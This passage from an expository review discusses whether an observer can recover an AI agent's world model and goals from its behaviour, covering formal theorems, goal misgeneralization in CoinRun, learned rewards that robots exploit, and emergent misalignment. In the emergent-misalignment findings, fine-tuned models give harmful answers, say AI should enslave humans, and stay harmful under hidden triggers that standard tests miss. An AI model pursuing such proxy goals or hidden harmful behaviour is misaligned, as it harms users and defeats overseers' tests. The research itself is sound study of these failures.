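3. The two shares differ, so colour affects shape. In the second story, setting the colour would leave shape alone, and the agent would switch at 0.714 both times.
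4. With the colours left as they were, it switches at 0.714, so 70 percent of all objects are round. Given the first two shares, half must be red.

The observer has recovered the whole causal model from the agent's choices about unseen objects. In larger problems, the procedure starts with the variables that affect the reward directly and works backwards through their causes.

The theorem has these conditions:

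1. The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its reward. This covers classifying an image but not walking through a maze, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks.
2. No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables.
3. Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the variables include every common cause of any two of them.
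4. The observer knows the reward function.
5. The agent decides optimally after every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it or reversing it.

Under these conditions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for almost every environment. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as when one variable changes the spread of a second variable but the reward depends only on the second variable's average.

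Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose average reward falls short of the best possible by at most δ, a shortfall called regret. When δ is small, the error in each recovered probability is at most an amount roughly proportional to δ. In the sorting example with δ = 0.05, the agent may choose wrongly whenever picking is worth between −0.05 and 0.05. With every object red, it could switch anywhere from q = 0.594 to q = 0.656, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. If colour changed the share of round objects by only one percentage point, the observer might miss the arrow.

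Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out a policy with low regret after any of these interventions, and for any other reward that depends on the same variables. Adapting well and having the model therefore require the same information. So if the training data fit both stories about the clay, no learning algorithm can guarantee an agent that copes when the factory changes the colours, unless the algorithm also assumes something that favours the right story.

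The equivalence is about the information in an agent's policy, and we can infer little from it about how the agent works. An agent could be an enormous list of the right choice for each intervention. It would satisfy the theorem, because the observer could compute the causal model from the list, but it might have no part devoted to colour.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal, which the agent receives as an instruction. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences.

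The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't randomise. The main assumption is that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Take the machine whose third lever leads to the red room 60 percent of the time, and suppose that the observer wants to recover this figure from the agent's choices. The observer offers the agent a composite goal with two options:

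- Pull the left lever first. Then try the third lever ten times from the red room, and land in the red room at most k times.
- Pull the right lever first. Then make the same ten attempts, and land in the red room more than k times.

No outcome satisfies both options, so the agent's first pull shows which one it is pursuing. It can always get back to the red room between attempts, so only the third lever's probability matters. When k is 5, the first option succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 63 percent, so a perfect agent pulls right. When k is 6, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, so it pulls left. To estimate the lever's probability, the observer subtracts ½ from the value of k at which the agent switches and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 0.55. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 60 and the estimate is 0.595. Repeating this for every state, action and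 outcome gives the whole transition table.

For an imperfect agent, the switch may come too early or too late. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that some estimate computed from the policy satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with 100 attempts has depth 201, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first pull adds one more. With δ = 0.1, the error for the third lever is at most about 0.05. Even if δ is 0.9, the error falls below 0.02 with 10,000 attempts, so an agent that usually fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

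An error of 0.01 is small for an event with a probability of 0.6, but it could make an event with a probability of 0.001 indistinguishable from an impossible one. The agent's policy may therefore contain little information about rare events, such as accidents.

The goals also have to extend more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect only at choosing its next state reveals no bound on any single transition probability. If it pulls the left lever when told to be in the red room next, the left lever must be at least as likely as the others to lead there. But that probability might be 0.01 for every lever, or 0.99.

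They tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 500 steps of experience, the transition probabilities recovered from the agents' policies had an average error of about 0.16. With 10,000 steps and long goals, the error was about 0.03. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the method seems to work even when agents are competent only on average. However, these agents planned with explicit world models learned from experience. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from a policy without access to the model itself, but it doesn't test agents built without one.

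The procedure recovers how the world works, on the assumption that the agent succeeds in it. If the agent instead chooses well according to its own model, which may be false, the same procedure recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. An agent that switched at k = 80 in 100 attempts would be acting on a model in which the third lever leads to the red room about 80 percent of the time. To call this a false belief, the observer has to assume that the agent understood the goal and reasoned well from its model, because an agent with a true model and a faulty way of counting could switch at the same point.

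Pursuing many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to interventions. Suppose an object's colour affects its shape within a single time step. To plan for any goal, the agent needs to know the probability that its next object will be red and round, but not whether the colour influenced the shape. It needs to know the direction of influence only if someone might start setting the colours.

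### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may randomise and may see only clues about the state. The observer now records the probability of each first pull and looks for the point where the agent switches from favouring one option to favouring the other.

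This works if δ is less than ½. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. For smaller δ and N attempts, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the third lever with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

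Surprisingly, the same bound holds when the agent cannot see the state, even if every room looks the same to it. This is because the goals have no deadline. By pulling levers at random, the agent will eventually try the third lever in the red room as often as the goal requires, without knowing when it has done so. It needs knowledge only for its first pull, where it has to choose the likelier option.

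The result therefore depends mostly on the competence assumption. The goals refer to hidden rooms, so an agent can choose correctly only if it already has accurate information about rooms it cannot see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the rooms. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because acting at random would no longer be good enough.

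Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The observer offers only a choice between landing in the red room on each of r attempts and missing it on each of s attempts. Suppose the agent prefers aiming for one red to aiming for one blue, but prefers aiming for one blue to aiming for two reds in a row. Then p is at least 1 − p, and p² is at most 1 − p, so p lies between 0.5 and 0.618. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N.

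### What one environment leaves open

All these results assume that the agent does well under many interventions or goals. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer who has watched an agent in one or a few environments can predict about its behaviour in a new one. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its world model, where utility rates how good an outcome is from 0 to 1. A belief is any probability that follows from the world model. They don't claim that the agent stores this model in any particular form.

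The agent is *grounded* in an environment if, for every decision it could make there, its model gives the true probabilities of everything that would follow. The observer knows these probabilities too, including those for the utility. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision there because another is better according to every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

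Suppose the change fixes a variable Z at the value z. Some cases would have had Z = z anyway, so the change doesn't affect them, and the observer already knows how they turn out. The observer has no data on how the other cases would turn out with Z = z. A decision looks worst if all of those other cases go badly and best if they all go well.

For a given decision, let w be the probability that Z = z occurs naturally, and v the probability that it occurs together with the context c that the agent sees. Let m be the average utility when both occur. The lowest and highest expected utilities that fit the data are

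L = mv / (v + 1 − w)

H = (mv + 1 − w) / (v + 1 − w)

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem is that the agent is weakly predictable exactly when some decision's L is greater than another decision's H. If the agent sees no context, v equals w and the formulas simplify to L = mw and H = mw + 1 − w.

### The medical AI in full

The medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. Both of its possible world models divide patients into five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see.

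| Type | Natural blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

The models agree on this whole table, so they agree on every probability that anyone could observe. They disagree about what happens when something changes a patient's natural blood pressure, such as a drug that holds everyone's at 1:

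| Type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | works | fails | works |
| 2 | fails | fails | works | fails |
| 3 | fails | works | works | fails |
| 4 | works | works | works | works |
| 5 | fails | works | works | fails |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Types 1 and 4 have a blood pressure of 1 anyway, so their results stay the same in both models. For the other three types, no data exist on treatment at this blood pressure, so the models can differ freely.

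Here w is 0.4. Among patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. According to the formulas, the expected utility of treatment 1 with the drug can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1, and that of treatment 0 anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

The *preference gap* is the expected utility of one treatment minus that of the other, according to the AI's model. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Under model B, the gap in favour of treatment 1 equals its lower bound of −0.4. Without any data both bounds would be −1, so the data do tighten them.

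The outcome would be different if w, the share of patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, were larger. If the success rates among these patients stayed the same, the value of treatment 1 would be at least w and the value of treatment 0 at most 1 − w/2, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 once w exceeded two thirds. At w = 0.9, treatment 1's advantage would be at least 0.35. An agent is easiest to predict when the change creates a situation that was already common.

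### What narrows the range, and what widens it

Watching the agent in more environments can narrow the range but never widen it. Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and heart rate, and only 20 percent of patients naturally have both values, which leaves 80 percent of cases unknown. If the AI is also grounded in a hospital that already fixes heart rate, and 40 percent of patients there have the required blood pressure, only 60 percent are unknown. For each treatment, the observer can use whichever environment gives the better bound.

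Causal assumptions can help even more. Suppose no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. Patients on the drug would then respond like patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, so treatment 1 would always work and treatment 0 would work half the time. The gap would be exactly 0.5, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under the weaker assumption that no such factor remains among patients who share some observed trait. But the assumption has to hold in the AI's model. If it holds for real patients but not in the model, the observer's prediction may be wrong.

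Other changes to the assumptions make the AI harder to predict:

| Assumption | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probabilities are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| They may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that agrees with 90 percent of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI pursues a proxy with no known relation to success | −1 | −1 |

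Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by sampling distributions close to the true one. The exact minimums are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9, because an error of 0.1 can reduce each relevant probability by that much.

The proxy is a goal the AI learned in training instead of the intended one, such as its own notion of a healthy patient. Treatment 1 is known to work for 40 percent of patients on the drug, and at least 90 percent of those successes also count as successes under the proxy, so treatment 1's proxy success rate is at least 0.36. Every patient given treatment 0 might also count as a success under the proxy, so treatment 1's rate minus treatment 0's could be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. Without a known link between the proxy and real success, the AI's record gives no information about what it will prescribe.

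An AI may also fail to detect small differences between its options. If it reliably prefers a treatment only when the gap is more than λ, the observer needs a lower bound above λ to rule anything out. In the example with w = 0.9, the lower bound of 0.35 would not be enough if λ were 0.4.

### When nobody says what has changed

Suppose the AI learns that something has changed how blood pressure works, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were. The change might have reversed everyone's blood pressure, so that types 1 and 4 now have a level of 0 and the other types a level of 1. Nobody has seen any type of patient at its new level, so a model that fits all the data can still assign any result to either treatment. The lowest gap is therefore −1 in both directions.

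Partial information about the change helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90 percent of them have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40 percent. For a patient at that level, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.56, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 may still be −1. These bounds aren't always the tightest possible, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

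### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Behaviour doesn't reveal some of the AI's beliefs even in the environment where the observer has complete data. One definition of fairness asks whether a person would have done equally well under the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Suppose 70 percent of the women who receive a loan do well. According to the AI's model, the share of these women who would have done well as men could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so that share minus the actual share could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the actual share is, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. The observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that, according to the AI's model, a decision is unfair in this sense, or that it is nearly fair. Definitions that compare the actual results of two groups don't have this problem.

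Behaviour reveals more about an agent's beliefs about harm. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient if the patient would have done better with a baseline treatment. If treatment 0 is the baseline, treatment 1 harms the patients for whom treatment 0 works and treatment 1 fails. Treatment 0 works for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 fails for 40 percent, so treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40 percent. In the table, it harms 20 percent, all of type 3. The paper's printed formula gives a different range, but it can't be right for this definition because it implies that everyone is harmed when both treatments always work. The corrected range still supports the paper's broader point that behaviour puts some limits on an AI's beliefs about harm.

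### Why the results are compatible

If the medical AI prescribed the best treatment after every intervention on blood pressure and on the hidden patient types, Richens and Everitt's procedure could recover the causal model from its prescriptions. Bellot and colleagues' observer has none of these prescriptions. The range of possible gaps narrows as the AI becomes grounded in more environments, and shrinks to a single number if one of those environments is the new one.

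An observer could also predict what the AI will prescribe to patients on the drug by assuming that it will be right about them. A clinical trial would show which treatment works better for these patients, and the AI would presumably prescribe that one. But its earlier prescriptions don't support the assumption, because an AI with the wrong model would have made the same ones. Asking the AI what it would prescribe helps only if it answers honestly, and its past behaviour can't guarantee that it will.

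The same gap remains after an observer has extracted a model from an agent's goals. Anyone can learn how the machine works from the answers to questions about the third lever, and could then plan for every other goal in the two rooms, but the agent itself might not. It could handle all the observer's questions about counting red rooms perfectly, then ignore an instruction to stay in the blue one.

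## What trained systems do when training leaves the concept open

The theorems show which concepts fit an agent's behaviour, but not which of them a trained system will use. To find out, researchers train systems on data that fit several concepts, then test them in situations where those concepts lead to different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a wide variety of computer-generated levels. Only the coin gave a reward, and it always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that went right earned as much as one that went to the coin.

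When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. Agents trained from ten different random seeds all behaved this way.

The coin did have a small effect on the agents' behaviour. A character running right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agents hit the coin more often than that.

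Agents missed the coin far less often in the test when just 2 percent of training levels had it in a random place, and increasing that share reduced the failures further.

The agents might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", since both fit their behaviour. To find out which, the experimenters let agents pass through the end wall. All 114 times agents reached the wall, they went through it and kept going right. The network also has a second part, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained together on the same rewards.

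Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reward for reaching the yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the yellow gem 89 percent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

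The maze with a yellow line is closest to the puzzle about red and round. The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour came from the network and how it learned. In the game with keys and chests, agents earned a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless, and some agents spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys they had already collected.

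Agents can learn a substitute goal even when it matches the intended one imperfectly. When the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied much smaller shares of distinguishing levels, which are levels where pursuing the substitute goal can reduce the agent's reward. They first explain that a small share may not be enough, because ordinary training maximises the average reward but usually stops a little short of the maximum. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal loses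 nothing in 99 percent of levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best and training may stop there.

The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret. An adversary chooses the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the adversary will choose levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

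This method's guarantee relies on the agent being able to see which level it is in. Some policy is therefore optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, however rare the level was in training, so its average regret is at most ε for any new mixture of the same levels.

This is consistent with the identifiability results, because it assumes that the trainer can produce levels that distinguish the two goals and has the correct reward for those levels. If the cheese is in the corner in every level available to the adversary, minimising regret won't separate the goals.

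Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless the share was around 10 percent. In the third, 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Training against an adversary usually worked with smaller shares, and the strongest version succeeded in all three worlds at every share tested. But that version calculated the best possible reward exactly, which can rarely be done outside simple simulations.

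The method failed when distinguishing levels were too rare. The adversaries found levels by sampling from the training distribution and keeping the ones with high regret, so they could not keep levels that were never sampled. One adversary also made small edits to the levels it had kept, but in the main experiments these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, training succeeded even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

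It also failed when the adversary's estimate of regret was wrong. The practical versions estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent had earned there. In the world with keys and chests, a distinguishing level had ten keys but only three chests, and an agent was unlikely to earn a high reward by chance. The estimate was then too low, so the agent's mistakes seemed to lose less reward than they did. With this estimate, training with the adversary that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

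### Reward models that use the wrong features

In these games the training reward was correct. Often nobody can write down a correct reward, so developers show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and train a network to predict the answers. This network, the reward model, then supplies the reward for training an agent.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with three simulated robots. They used the known true reward to generate more than 50,000 comparisons for training. They then compared agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one.

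| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the true reward | Success with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97 percent | 83 percent | 10 percent |
| Feeding a person | 98 percent | 99 percent | 60 percent |
| Scratching an itch | 93 percent | 97 percent | 1 percent |

The agents were able to get a high learned reward. In the reaching task, agents trained on the learned reward scored an average of 45 on it, while agents trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The arm had learned to fold up and spin because the learned reward rose with the speed of one of its joints.

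The feeding robot went wrong because its learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, while the true reward depended on the distance between them. As the spoon moves from 10 centimetres in front of the mouth to 10 centimetres behind it, the distance falls from 10 to 0 and rises back to 10, but the signed difference falls from 10 to −10. A robot that minimises the distance stops at the mouth, while one that minimises the signed difference keeps going past it. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where the two quantities are equal.

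A test on new comparisons missed the problem because those comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. The problem appeared when an agent was trained on the reward, because the agent searched for whatever scored highest and so moved into situations the data did not cover. An error that affects few of the test comparisons can therefore determine most of what the agent does.

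Irrelevant inputs made this more likely. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the arm's actions, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. Agents performed much better when the experimenters removed these extra inputs, and generally did worse the more of these inputs remained. Throughout the study, accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted agents' performance poorly, and some reward models with more than 99 percent accuracy still produced agents that performed badly.

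Choosing which examples a person compares may help a system learn the intended concept. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid-world tasks with misleading features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. The recorded agents went straight to the goal and stopped there, so still water predicted success. The researchers' method picks the examples whose ranking would be most informative about the reward, and a person then ranks them. It had the highest average score of the four methods in five of the six tasks. In one task with lava, for example, it scored 17.7 and standard preference learning scored 8.7. The gains came mainly from fewer runs learning the misleading feature, but the statistical support is modest because each task had only five runs.

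### One hundred runs of the same training

The CoinRun agents all learned the same wrong goal, but language models trained on the same data can give different answers from one another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, when they trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained network and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

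On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same answer to 93 percent of the questions on average. A second test used sentences designed to detect reliance on word overlap. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that predicts implication whenever the same words appear in both sentences will get this wrong. On questions where two nouns had swapped places like this, the copies scored between 0 and 66 percent, with an average of 19. In another category, which included phrases such as "the judge behind the manager", scores ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

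Guessing would score 50 percent, so most copies seem to have relied heavily on word overlap, and none had mastered the grammar. Each seems to have combined grammar and overlap to a different degree, rather than using only one of them, but their scores on the standard test barely differed.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many solutions that fit the data about equally well, so small accidents determine which one a copy reaches. They expected even more variation if the copies also differed in their pre-training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) later tested this. On questions where word overlap gives the wrong answer, two models agreed 88 percent of the time if they shared the same pre-training and 82 percent if their pre-training seeds differed.

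Whether copies of a network learn the same rule also depends on the type of network. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on artificial sentences that fitted two grammatical rules equally well. For some kinds, every copy followed the same rule, but for others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and some strongly preferred the other. An observer who tested only one copy of a network of the second kind could easily mistake a chance result of training for an effect of the network's design.

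### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found a more surprising kind of generalisation in language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they took models that already behaved well and trained them further (fine-tuned them) to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

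The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, such as "give harmful answers to everyone". Every training request was about code, so nothing in the data favoured the narrow rule.

How often the broad behaviour appeared depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group found harmful answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on a set of 48 chosen in advance. When the group trained a model on the same sort of code, but with requests explaining that it was for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about why someone would write it.

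By November 2026, researchers had produced the effect with many other kinds of data, including bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a model that was deceptive 20 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterwards would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

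Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score. Qwen has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method changed only some parts of it, so its resistance may not carry over to other methods. Each combination of model and dataset had only one run, so variation between seeds could not be measured.

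Their comparison also repeats the BERT result in a new setting. Most earlier studies summarised emergent misalignment as a single rate on a few standard questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight most common questions. In 68 percent of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18.

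### Looking for the narrow solution

Training a model to learn only a narrow rule has turned out to be difficult, even when the data fit that rule as well as a broad one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

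Zhang's group looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice under several schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but gave much safer answers on other subjects. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked more questions, as we would expect if the differences were mostly noise. This is limited evidence that no narrow solution exists, because the schedules did nothing to discourage the broad one. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different broad solutions.

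Nadaf intervened more directly, by blocking a small set of directions in a model's internal state throughout fine-tuning. He found these directions by comparing the model's internal states when it read the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The share of harmful answers on other subjects fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so this did not produce a narrow solution either.

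A more obvious remedy is to add training examples of good answers on other subjects, since a model that is harmful to everyone would not give those answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines this approach and two others. One is to fine-tune the model on good answers afterwards. The other, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will behave badly only when told to. After any of the three, a model could appear safe in standard tests but still be broadly harmful in contexts that acted as triggers.

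We can explain this result by looking at which rules still fit. Good answers on other subjects exclude "always give harmful answers", but not "give harmful answers whenever the conversation resembles the bad examples". The second rule is narrower than the first but still covers much more than insecure code, and a tester has to guess what counts as a resemblance. The study found that the triggers can be hard to predict.

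### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

One explanation is that language models already have features for different kinds of speaker, because they learned to predict text by many different people. Harmful answers are evidence that the speaker is careless or malicious. If the model uses the same speaker feature whatever the subject, changing that feature fits the training data and also alters its answers on every other subject. A narrow rule would need the same change plus a condition that limits it to one subject.

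Nadaf's experiments give this account some support. The directions he found were similar in four unrelated subjects and existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding them to the original model produced harmful answers up to 45 percent of the time. But all the measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and one important check failed. The model gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8 percent after fine-tuning on the same code for a security course. If the model had inferred a malicious speaker from the insecure code, the first range should have been higher.

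Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the average training question in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. When they instead told the original models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance.

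They also changed the format of the training data but not its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This reduced the rate of harmful answers by about half on average. A model that had simply inferred that the speaker was evil should have been less sensitive to the format.

These findings rule out a persona that takes over completely, but not one that becomes stronger when a question resembles the training data. Such a persona would also explain the triggers in *Conditional misalignment*. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still open, partly because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and datasets.

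### Whether learners prefer the same concepts

The number of concepts that fit would matter less if learners nearly always chose the same one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven bits and return one. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which left 2⁶⁴ rules that fitted the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, but the networks did much better when the true rule was simple.

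To see why, the researchers gave untrained networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule each one computed. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones. A rule whose compressed description is K bits long has a probability of at most roughly 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants. With a equal to 1, each extra bit halves that limit. This preference for simple rules matters because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a learner without it would nearly always find a complex one. When the researchers weakened the preference by starting with larger random weights, the networks did much worse on simple rules.

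Training then works roughly as if it removed the rules that don't fit and left the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The choice among the remaining rules therefore comes from the preference for simplicity, as it did for the observer who favoured "red" from the start.

Two other hypotheses predict that learners will have similar concepts. The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has a limited number of useful high-level summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", and that very different learners will discover them. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. One of their reasons is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one.

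If these hypotheses are right, they rule out many of the strange concepts the theorems allow. We would not expect a CoinRun agent to learn "go right until Friday". But "coin" and "right" are both ordinary, useful concepts, and an agent could represent both and still pursue the wrong one. Similarly, a hundred sorting agents could all have the same detectors for colour and shape, while half picked red objects and half round ones.

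The same problem arises even if the representations match perfectly. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) proposes that an invertible function connects the representations of BERT models that started from different random weights. Each model's representations could then be converted exactly into another's, but the models could still use them differently. The paper also cites a finding that changing only the fine-tuning seed alters about 8 percent of a model's answers on the task McCoy and colleagues used.

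A shared preference for simplicity can make learners agree on the wrong concept. All ten CoinRun seeds led to "go right", which was probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. In Mingard's experiments, the rule that networks with a strong simplicity preference found most often was typically simpler than the true one. What counts as simple also depends on the learner. The maze agents chose colour over shape, but a person who asked for "the yellow line" might care more about the shape.

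We can't estimate from these experiments how often the simplest concept that fits is the wrong one, because researchers designed most of them to produce that outcome, for example by putting the coin at the end of every level. The BERT result is more informative because the training sentences came from a standard dataset that nobody had built to mislead. Betley's group also discovered emergent misalignment by accident. In both cases the training data looked adequate until researchers tested BERT on sentences about doctors visiting lawyers, or asked a coding model about something other than code.

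## Whether looking inside settles the question

The experimenters who moved the coin learned which goal their agents were pursuing because they could build a level that separated the two goals. Sometimes nobody can think of such a situation or, as with the rule "red until Friday, round afterwards", nobody can create it yet. But an agent with that rule has to keep track of the date. If the agent is an artificial neural network, an observer can record every number it computes, look for the part that tracks the date, and set that part to Saturday.

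Looking inside an agent can show which concepts it uses only if the observer knows what each internal part stands for. That can be as hard to work out as the agent's rule, because many different internals could produce the same behaviour, and the same internals can fit several descriptions.

### One function, three networks

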